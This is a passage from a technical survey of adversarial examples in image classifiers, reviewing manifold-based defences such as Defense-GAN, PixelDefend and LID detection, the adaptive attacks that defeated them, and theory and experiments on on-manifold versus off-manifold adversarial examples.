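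Against the strongest attack tried on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 steps, PixelDefend raised accuracy from 0% to 46%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. The improvement from 32% to 70% reported in the abstract compares the best adversarially trained network with another adversarially trained network that also had PixelDefend.

Song and colleagues expected the whole system to be difficult to attack. When they tried, the gradient vanished in the long chain of computations, and ten hours spent on 100 images produced nothing that fooled the system. They released their code and invited others to try.

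### Searching a generator's outputs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to produce realistic images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into an image. Because $z$ has far fewer entries than the image has pixels, the possible outputs form a low-dimensional surface, so a GAN models the data manifold more literally than a PixelCNN does.

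Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, projected images onto this surface before classifying them:

1. Choose ten latent vectors at random.
2. From each, take 200 gradient steps that reduce $\lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2$, the squared distance between the generated image and the input.
3. Give the closest generated image to the classifier.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, described the same idea under the name Invert-and-Classify and added a rule that the system rejects an input if the closest image it finds is too far away. They introduced the method only to show how to break it.

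On MNIST, a strong attack left four undefended classifiers with accuracies of 3–14%. In the same test, the classifiers reached 92–99% with Defense-GAN, while with MagNet they reached 2–4%. Samangouei and colleagues warned that their defence depends on the quality of the GAN, which is difficult to train. They also found that too many search steps reduced accuracy under attack because the generator began to reproduce parts of the perturbation, so its outputs evidently included more than natural digits.

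### Measuring dimension around an input

One can also look for off-manifold inputs without modelling the manifold. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input. If the data are spread evenly, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions.

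Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn example lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The local intrinsic dimensionality at $x$ is the limit of $rF'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ goes to zero. When $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, this equals $m$. Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances $r_1 \le \ldots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest examples:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

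For example, if a point lies on a line with twenty neighbours at distances 1, 2, …, 20, the formula gives 1.14, close to the true dimension of 1. If the point moves 20 units perpendicular to the line, the distances run only from 20.02 to 28.3. The neighbours are then all about equally far away, as they would be in a space of many dimensions, and the estimate rises to 4.9. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to score high because they lie slightly off the manifold and their neighbours come from more than one class.

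Their detector computes the estimate in every layer of the classifier, using distances between the layer's outputs for different images. For each input, it uses the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours from a random batch of 100 training images. A separate, simple classifier, trained on adversarial, natural and noisy images, then uses the estimates to decide whether the input is an attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector ranked an adversarial example from the strongest attack above an unattacked image 98.9% of the time, compared with 93.8% for a combination of two earlier measures. It did so 82.4% of the time for examples from the fast gradient sign method.

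The method revealed less about the data manifold than its motivation suggests. On CIFAR-10, the estimates distinguished adversarial examples only in the last few layers, and most clearly in the softmax output. This shows that the network responded unusually to the images, but not that the images themselves lay off the manifold in the ambient space. Ma and colleagues also tested an attack designed to keep the estimate low, and the full detector caught every attempt.

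### What adaptive attacks found

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already given reasons for caution about such results. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they bypassed ten detection methods from seven papers. One was the density detector from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, which became much less effective once the attack took the density into account. Many of the ten missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. The detectors had often picked up regularities of particular attacks.

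In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), the same two researchers then bypassed MagNet more than 99% of the time with only slightly larger perturbations. They bypassed APE-GAN, which projects images with a GAN, every time. Adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of MagNet also worked on the original, contrary to Meng's hope that attacks on one autoencoder would fail on another. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found that attackers who didn't know MagNet was there could still bypass it by measuring the perturbation with the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the sizes of all its changes, instead of $L_2$.

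In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven of them, including the three in the last rows of the table below, relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, for example, put a long computation in front of the classifier, and backpropagating through this computation makes the gradient useless. Attacks that didn't depend on this gradient still found adversarial examples.

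| Defence | Data | Result first reported | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | below 1% |
| PixelDefend alone | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | caught every adaptive attack | 5% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 92–99% | 55%, later 3% |

Some of the later tests used different perturbation limits from the original ones. PixelDefend's limit stayed practically the same, however, and at that limit Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 47%, in line with what they had originally claimed. The two defences had looked equally good until someone designed an attack for PixelDefend.

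One symptom of obfuscated gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues is that attacks do worse when the attacker knows more about the model. The Defense-GAN paper had already reported such results on MNIST. Attackers with full access to the classifier and the defence left accuracy at 96–99%, while attackers who had to work with a substitute network lowered it to 88–94% with perturbations of the same size. Extra knowledge can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the 96–99% figures were too high.

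Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found further weaknesses in the dimension-based detector without attacking it. Its performance depended on how confident the classifier was in the wrong answer, and it was ineffective on adversarial examples made for a different network.

### Why projection failed

Defense-GAN's accuracy was 55%, even though Athalye and colleagues put the accuracy of its underlying principle at 0%. The figures differ because one fault in the defence partly hid another.

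The generator's own outputs are already on the surface, so a perfect projection returns them unchanged and cannot correct any that the classifier gets wrong. Such misclassified images existed close to the test digits, so the principle behind the defence fails completely. In practice, the search was inexact and usually returned a slightly different image, which the classifier often got right. Jalal and colleagues designed an attack that allowed for this inaccuracy. It reduced accuracy to 3%, or 5% with the original paper's search settings. Their perturbations had an $L_2$ length of up to 4.0, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.14. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still lists this attack as the one that broke the defence.

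An imperfect search happened to protect Defense-GAN, but it more often causes errors, because it can stop at an image of the wrong class when a closer image of the right class exists. This is why Defense-GAN's accuracy depended heavily on the number of random starting points for the search.

A poor model of the manifold causes errors even when the search is exact. If the model leaves out some natural images, projection changes them unnecessarily, which probably accounts for some of the accuracy that MagNet and PixelDefend lost on clean images. If it includes unnatural images, projection leaves part of the perturbation in place, as happened in Defense-GAN after too many search steps. Later purification defences used diffusion models, which represent natural images much better, but a better model doesn't fix a classifier that misclassifies the model's own outputs.

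Jalal and colleagues demonstrated such mistakes on images of faces. They searched a generator's outputs for pairs of almost identical faces that a gender classifier would label differently. The classifier gave different labels to 57% of the pairs that were close enough. Many of these faces had features of both classes, so some of the disagreements reflect ambiguous faces rather than clear errors.

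They then used similar pairs for adversarial training, without projection. On MNIST, with perturbations of $L_2$ length up to 1.5, this gave a robust accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier method they tested. But accuracy was still 95.2% at a length of 2.5, although they had trained the network only for lengths up to 1.5. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign when much larger perturbations hardly increase an attack's success, so the test may have missed adversarial examples.

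### Generators that join separate classes

A continuous generator that produces images of two classes must also produce pairs of nearly identical images that the classifier labels differently. Moving gradually from a latent vector that produces a 3 to one that produces a 7 changes the image gradually, and the classifier's label has to switch somewhere along the way. If the two class manifolds are separate, some of the images in between lie on neither.

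Jang and colleagues tried to turn this into a theorem about probability densities. They assume that the data come from $n_X$ separate class manifolds with some noise added, and that the latent vectors come from a mixture of $n_Z$ normal distributions. GANs usually use a single normal distribution, so $n_Z = 1$. According to the theorem, if $n_Z < n_X$, the high-density regions of the data and of the generator's outputs have different numbers of connected pieces.

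1. Noise spreads the data around each manifold, but the density falls below a threshold $\lambda$ beyond some distance $\delta$. If the manifolds are more than $2\delta$ apart and $\lambda$ is low enough, the region with density at least $\lambda$ contains all the manifolds, and no connected piece of it contains two of them. The region therefore has at least $n_X$ pieces.
2. The high-density region of the latent distribution has at most $n_Z$ pieces. A continuous function can't tear a connected piece apart, so the corresponding region of outputs also has at most $n_Z$.
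3. If $n_Z < n_X$, some piece of the output region must contain two pieces of the data region. Take a continuous function that is 0 on one of these and 1 on the other. Somewhere in the connected piece it must equal ½, and that point lies outside the data region.

The second step assumes that the high-density outputs are exactly the images of the high-density latent vectors. This does not always hold, so the theorem is too strong as stated. A generator can lower the density by stretching space. In one dimension, for example, a continuous increasing function can turn a single bell curve into two narrow peaks with almost no density between them.

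The set of all possible outputs is still connected, so it contains a bridge between the classes even if the generator almost never samples from it. This is a problem for Defense-GAN because its search for the closest output doesn't account for how rare an output is, and so can end up on the bridge. Increasing $n_Z$ can make the bridge easier to avoid but doesn't remove it, since a mixture of normal distributions also covers the whole latent space.

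Jang and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in the plane: two interlocking half-circles, three spirals and two concentric circles, with each curve as its own class. They compared a class-ignorant generator, which used one fewer normal distribution than there were classes, with a class-aware generator, which learned each class from a separate distribution. They moved points 0.2 away from the curves at right angles, projected them back and measured the average distance from the original points.

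| Data | Class-ignorant generator | Class-aware generator |
|---|---|---|
| Half-circles (two-moons) | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

The class-aware generator reduced the error by 71–77%. However, leaving the altered points in place would have given an error of only 0.2. Compared with that, the class-ignorant projection increased the error on all three datasets, while the class-aware one reduced it slightly on two and increased it on the spirals. Distance alone doesn't determine whether a projection preserves the class, since a projected point can move far along the correct curve and still keep its class.

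The comparison also changes two things at once, because the class-aware search started separately in each class, which by itself makes it less likely to end on the wrong curve. With images, the codimension is in the thousands instead of 1, and a defender would first have to determine how many separate pieces the data form. There could be more pieces than classes, because a single class may form several, such as 7s with and without a crossbar.

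## Adversarial examples on the manifold, 2018–2024

Projection defences rely on the classifier being correct everywhere on the class manifolds. Jalal and colleagues cast doubt on this when they found misclassified faces and digits among a generator's outputs. But a generator only approximates the real manifold, so its flaws could explain the errors. Ruling this out requires data whose manifold is known exactly.

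Gilmer and colleagues built a dataset for *Adversarial Spheres* in which the two classes lie on separate manifolds by construction. Each input is a point in a space with $D = 500$ dimensions. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Each sphere is a class manifold with $d = 499$ and codimension 1, and the gap between them is 0.3. A perfect classifier only has to compare an input's distance from the centre with a threshold between 1 and 1.3.

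### Errors too rare to sample

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. Their attack, which returns to the sphere after every step, still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors are on the manifold and keep their true class because they lie on the inner sphere.

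The classifier's answer changed at points nearer than the errors on the sphere. Moving 0.15 straight outwards from the inner sphere reaches the midpoint between the spheres, where even a perfect classifier may change its answer. A change there is harmless, but the errors on the sphere are unambiguous.

A simpler network helps explain how such errors arise. After a rotation of the axes, it computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ from the input's coordinates $z_i$ and assigns the input to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Training on 50 million points put all of them in this range. After training on only a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range.

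On a random point, the coefficients that are too large are offset by the smaller ones. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length along each group of axes, so the sum is close to 0.8 and the point is classified correctly. An attacker can move the point 0.36 along the sphere, so that five-sixths of its squared length lies along the axes with coefficient 1.1. The sum is then 1, and any further move in that direction causes an error. A random point almost never has its squared length split so unevenly between the two groups.

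When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution and continued training, errors reappeared even though the average loss fell. This happened because training minimizes the average loss, which can fall even as the network begins to misclassify some points.

### Why rare errors are close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the spheres any classifier with a small error rate has errors close to most points. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the inner sphere that it misclassifies. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

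$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) introduces the idea with its oldest version, for shapes in the plane. Of all shapes with a given area, a disc has the shortest edge, so adding a thin border enlarges it the least. On a sphere, the corresponding shape is a cap, the piece removed by a flat cut. If a classifier must get 1% of the sphere wrong, the errors are farthest from the other points on average when they all lie in one cap.

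In high dimensions, even this arrangement leaves errors close to most points. The squares of a point's $D$ coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size. If the cap is centered on the north pole, almost every point lies near the equator, and a cap that holds 1% of the sphere must extend almost to the equator. In three dimensions, the edge of such a cap is at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions it is at $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$, and in 10,000 dimensions at 0.023. A point on the equator has to move only about that far to reach an error.

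The distance grows very slowly as accuracy improves. To double it from 0.10 to 0.21 in 500 dimensions, the error rate must fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and the distances they measured were close to the largest possible for each error rate. The network that made no errors on the test points had an average distance of 0.18, somewhat below the 0.23 possible at an error rate of one in ten million.

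*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses a related inequality to derive limits that do not depend on the shape of the boundary between classes. Adversarial examples are still avoidable on the two spheres, because the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between examples can classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. Two random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer sphere, so the method can use these distances to tell the spheres apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere, at about 1.64, than to others on its own sphere.

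The argument considers only movement along the sphere, so the dimension that matters is the manifold's own. When Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. On a sphere with $d = 30$, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance of about 0.42. The spheres are therefore a counterexample to the idea that a well-trained classifier must be right all along well-separated manifolds, but they are a poor model of data with few intrinsic dimensions. (Explanations based on codimension concern the directions that lead off a manifold.)

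### Images leave more room for robustness

If natural images were distributed like points on a sphere, the same inequality would force even an accurate image classifier to have errors close to most images. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average $L_2$ distance of 6.59 from MNIST images. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than its accuracy required.

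The difference arises because a sphere varies equally in all directions, while handwritten digits vary greatly in some and hardly at all in others. The hypothetical errors lay at the extreme of a high-variance direction, far from most digits. Gilmer and colleagues also placed a set of errors along a low-variance direction. That set contained only 0.01% of the images, yet the average distance from the images to it was 0.084. This is close to the idea of boundary tilting, since the direction in which the errors lie can matter far more than their number.

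Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to measure this limit. For a set $E$ of misclassified inputs, let $E_\varepsilon$ be all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of it, which are the ones an attacker can turn into errors. Their concentration function is

$$h(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \min_{E:\ \Pr(E)\,\ge\,\alpha} \Pr(E_\varepsilon)$$

A classifier with an error rate of at least $\alpha$ must have an error rate of at least $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ under attacks of size up to $\varepsilon$. Here $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ is the smallest fraction of the data that any set containing at least a fraction $\alpha$ can cover once it is expanded by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched among sets built from boxes. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, they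 found a set that contained 5.9% of the images before expansion and 18.1% after.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) instead used sets with a single flat boundary, placed along directions in which the images vary strongly. When expanded by the perturbation limit, their best set grew only from 5.2% to 6.3% of images. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of images could therefore be robust on more than 93%, whereas Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 47% at the same limit. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples in these datasets. They showed that a suitable set of errors exists, but not that any learning algorithm could find a classifier that makes only those errors.

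### Letters with a known manifold

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduced FONTS, a dataset made to look for on-manifold errors in images. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. An image has 28 × 28 pixels, but the letter, the typeface and six transformation parameters determine it completely. The images of one letter in one typeface therefore form a manifold of dimension $d = 6$ in a space of dimension $D = 784$. The program that draws them is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to search over the six parameters.

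Stutz and colleagues also used three collections of real images: handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces labelled male or female (CelebA). Nobody knows the manifolds of these, so they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN combines an autoencoder with a GAN: its encoder turns an image $x$ into a latent vector $z$, and its decoder, which serves as the GAN's generator, turns $z$ back into an image. The attack changes the latent vector by $\zeta$:

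$$\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta} \; L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\ y\big)$$

Here $\eta = 0.3$, so each entry of the latent vector can change by at most 0.3. The decoder converts every candidate into an image, which should keep the search on the manifold.

A small latent change can change the true class. Moving along the data manifold can turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then labels the image a 6 is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore counted an image $\tilde{x}$ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original class $y$ was still the most probable one under the true data distribution, so that $p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x})$ for every other class $y'$. Nobody can compute these probabilities for photographs, so they used a separate decoder for each class as a substitute, assuming that a decoder trained only on 5s produces only 5s.

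### Four findings about real and artificial images

Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles. Stutz and colleagues attacked FONTS images with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, then searched for the image on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. The closest image was nearly always the original, so the adversarial example's distance from the manifold was about as large as the perturbation. They found the same on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold near each image by a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

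This result agrees with the off-manifold explanation but is weak evidence for it. In a space with 784 dimensions, a random direction has on average less than 1% of its squared length along a six-dimensional manifold, so almost any perturbation would leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, whether or not leaving it caused the misclassification. The result is also less encouraging for projection defences than it looks, because the search on FONTS kept the correct letter and typeface fixed, and a defender wouldn't know them.

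On-manifold adversarial examples also existed in every dataset, though they were much harder to find. The changes were recognisable, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar, whereas ordinary perturbations looked like noise.

As Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, very clearly on FONTS and EMNIST and less so on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially ordinary generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. An on-manifold adversarial example is a natural image that the classifier gets wrong, and the attack is a way of finding it.

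The success of ordinary attacks, by contrast, hardly changed with the test error, except in adversarially trained networks. Gilmer and colleagues had concluded that classifiers on the spheres would become more robust only if their error rate fell. The experiments with images support this for errors on the manifold, but more training data did little against attacks not confined to it.

Stutz and colleagues also argued that robustness and accuracy do not necessarily conflict, because more data improved accuracy without making a given kind of network less robust. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, which they attributed to the network also having to learn to resist noise-like patterns that never occur in natural images. On FONTS, an adversarially trained network needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of a normally trained one.

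### Training on hard images from the manifold

If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. On-manifold adversarial training does this by moving the attacker's search from the pixels to the latent vector:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta),\ y_n\big)$$

On FONTS, this raised accuracy considerably, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs modelled the data less well. Searching instead for the worst shift, rotation, shear or scaling of each training image restored the gain on both datasets and worked better than applying these changes at random. This variant needs no generator, but it requires knowing in advance which changes preserve the class.

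In *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) also avoided generative networks, by modelling the manifold with a method derived from the neighbour graphs that Belkin and Niyogi had introduced to semi-supervised learning. Their images were computer renderings of seven kinds of vehicle, and each vehicle's manifold had two known dimensions, the horizontal and vertical viewing angles. At every step, the attack computes the classifier's gradient, keeps only the part along the manifold, moves the image in that direction and projects it back onto the manifold.

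In one case the attack turned a correctly classified pickup truck into a misclassified one seen from about 39 degrees above. The network had trained only on views from 10 to 30 degrees, so this on-manifold attack had clearly found a gap in generalisation. Mahler and colleagues also found that the part of the gradient along the manifold was several orders of magnitude smaller than the whole. Projecting a random direction onto the manifold would shrink it by only a little over two orders for images of 128 × 128 pixels, so the classifier was probably less sensitive to a change of view than to other changes of the same size. But they demonstrated the method on only a few images.

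### Stronger attacks through a generator

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reported that approximately on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that on-manifold attacks are harder to carry out. Their main attack also searches the latent space of a generator that takes the class as an input. The table gives the percentage of images the classifiers labeled correctly. "Latent training" is adversarial training with the latent attack.

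| Data | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
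| ImageNet | Latent | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

Against ordinarily trained networks, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10. It was far stronger against adversarially trained networks on all three datasets, but the two attacks' limits are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the latent vector by up to 0.1. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, a small latent change can alter the image a great deal. An adversarially trained network learns to resist small pixel changes, so it is unsurprising that it fails against larger ones.

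The results show that protection against one kind of attack does not carry over to the other. Training on both kinds gave about 96% accuracy under either attack on MNIST, but only 28.5% under the latent attack on CIFAR-10. Latent training improved accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images but reduced it sharply on CIFAR-10, so the benefit that Stutz and colleagues found on simple images does not hold for every dataset.

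Xiao and colleagues compared $L_2$ attacks of equal size, restricting the perturbations either to the directions in which the images of a class vary most or to those in which they vary least. On CIFAR-10, with 500 of the 3,072 directions available, an ordinary network's accuracy was 12% under attacks along the high-variance directions and 22% under attacks along the low-variance directions, compared with about 5% under an unrestricted attack. Perturbations that follow the main variation in the data can therefore be at least as harmful as those that avoid it.

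The corresponding figures for an adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. The two attacks restricted to 1,000 directions each reduced accuracy to between 58% and 67%, while an unrestricted attack reduced it only to 73%. An unrestricted attacker could have used any of the restricted perturbations, so either the tests must have had different limits or the unrestricted attack must have failed to find many perturbations that cause errors. The text also attributes the lower of the two restricted results to the low-variance directions, which contradicts its conclusion and may be a mistake.

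Their theory explains why adversarial training concentrates on low-variance directions. For normally distributed data, they calculated the variance that an adversarially trained model assigns to a direction whose true variance is $\lambda$:

$$\lambda' = \lambda\left(\frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\frac14}\right)$$

The constant $L$ sets the attacker's penalty for large perturbations. With $L = 1$, a variance of 1 becomes 2.6 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 1.1, so the ratio between them falls from 100 in the original data to 2.4 in the trained model. In effect, the model assigns substantial variance to directions in which natural data have almost none.

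### When "off the manifold" means low variance

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms differently. On-manifold features vary a lot, and off-manifold features vary little, even if they help to identify the class. The paper's example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Whether the animal has a beak varies much less and separates the remaining cases.

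The classes are "inseparable on the manifold" in this sense if the high-variance features are not enough to tell them apart, though they can still be perfectly separable in the ambient space. A classifier then has to use the low-variance features, which gradient descent learns slowly because it uses one step size for every direction. That step must be small enough for the highest-variance direction, where the loss curves most sharply. For a linear classifier, Haldar and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance direction grows with the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations. If wing length varies ten times as much as the beak feature, learning to use the beak takes about a hundred times as many steps.

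Training can therefore appear complete too early, because the classifier soon gets nearly all the data right while its boundary is still badly placed along the low-variance feature. A small change in that feature can then move an input across the boundary. Adversarial training would help because its perturbations add variance to that feature, which speeds up learning. If this argument is right, boundaries can tilt without overfitting, and much longer training on unperturbed images should make a network more robust.

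Haldar and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with a second-order optimiser, which adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction. Accuracy under attacks of up to 0.3 per pixel rose to about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST, although the networks were trained only on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 4,000 epochs with an ordinary optimiser reached about 60% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel, compared with 47% for an adversarially trained network.

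Gradient masking could produce the same figures. The loss was close to zero after about ten epochs. From then on, a network can keep lowering it by enlarging its logits, which can make the gradient too small to guide an attack. Haldar and colleagues attacked the networks only with projected gradient descent, which relies on that gradient. The improvement also disappeared when the networks contained batch normalisation, layers that rescale internal values during training. Haldar and colleagues attributed this to the different kind of boundary such networks tend to learn. An attack that accounts for enlarged logits would test the prediction much better.

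Much of the apparent conflict over on-manifold attacks comes from differences in what the term covers and how far the attacker may go.

| Study | What counts as on the manifold | Limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | The exact sphere | None; they measured the distance to the first error found |
| Stutz and colleagues, FONTS | Every image the drawing program can produce | 0.3 for each latent value |
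| Stutz and colleagues, other data | Outputs of a VAE-GAN trained on one class | 0.3 for each latent value |
| Xiao and colleagues, latent attack | Outputs of a generator for the class | 1, 0.1 or 0.02 in latent space, depending on the data |
| Xiao and colleagues, restricted attack | A flat surface along the 500 or more directions of highest variance | $L_2$ length in pixels |
| Haldar and colleagues | High-variance features | Largest change to any pixel |

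The flat surface is an especially loose approximation because a curved manifold can extend into many more directions than it has dimensions. A circle, for example, has one dimension ($d = 1$) but spans a plane. Most points on a 500-dimensional flat surface could therefore be far from any natural image.

### Whether a learned manifold can vouch for an image

Outside artificial datasets, researchers call an example on-manifold because a generative model produced it, which shows only that the example lies on the model's approximation of the manifold. Some of the letters the VAE-GANs generated for FONTS were misshapen, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledged that these were not strictly on the true manifold. On CelebA, most of their on-manifold examples were unrealistic. When a single generator covers several classes, its approximation also includes regions that connect the classes.

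Human judgement offers a check that doesn't depend on the model. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a test for attacks that have no limit on pixel changes. For an attack to pass, people must give the altered image the same class as the original and, on average, rate the two as about equally likely to be unmodified. They compare altered images with others from the same collection, not with ideal photographs, so an attack isn't penalised for old or badly lit images if the originals share those faults.

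One study tested six attacks by collecting more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people on images based on ImageNet. Three of the attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified, so a better generator alone was not enough. The result shows that the altered images as a group differ visibly from the originals, though it can't prove that any particular image is off the manifold.

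*NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that combine features of two classes. In a plot of image features, the adversarial images formed clusters between the natural images of the true class and those of the class the classifier wrongly chose. The paper likens them to natural test errors, in which a classifier relies on misleading context. This comparison is plausible if natural images also occur in that region. If they don't, the adversarial images lie in a gap between the class manifolds. Their position in the plot can't show which is the case.

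Recent work often uses the term still more loosely. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of some attacks between networks to perturbations that drift off the manifold. In practice, its "projection" can be as simple as resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels. These operations remove fine detail, which may well help an attack to transfer, but they contain no model of natural images, so they would leave an unnatural picture, such as one made of large, randomly coloured squares, almost unchanged.

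*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) divides a classifier's expected loss under attack into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, according to how far an example's features are from those of its class. Its proof treats the off-manifold part as small because off-manifold regions have negligible probability under the data distribution. This is reasonable for natural inputs, but attackers choose their inputs, and on FONTS and EMNIST ordinary attacks almost always left the manifold as measured in pixels. The off-manifold part is small only if attacks seldom push the features far from their class, which the probability of natural images doesn't guarantee.

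## Why classifiers are exposed in directions off the manifold, 2018–2024

Almost any direction in a high-dimensional space leads off the data manifold, so it is unsurprising that ordinary attacks nearly always do. The harder question is why a trained classifier changes its answer after such a short step in a direction along which the data do not vary. In the earlier example, all data have $v = 0$ and the classifier computes the score $u + cv$, so an explanation has to account for a large $c$. Between 2018 and 2024, different researchers blamed the small share of the surrounding space that lies close to a training example, a decision boundary that training pulls towards the data, random starting weights that training never corrects, and faint patterns that do predict the class.

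### Where the boundary ought to be

Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, started from the best boundary a classifier could have, the decision axis. It is the set of points in the ambient space that are equally close to two or more class manifolds and no closer to any other. For two classes that lie on parallel sheets, it is the sheet halfway between them.

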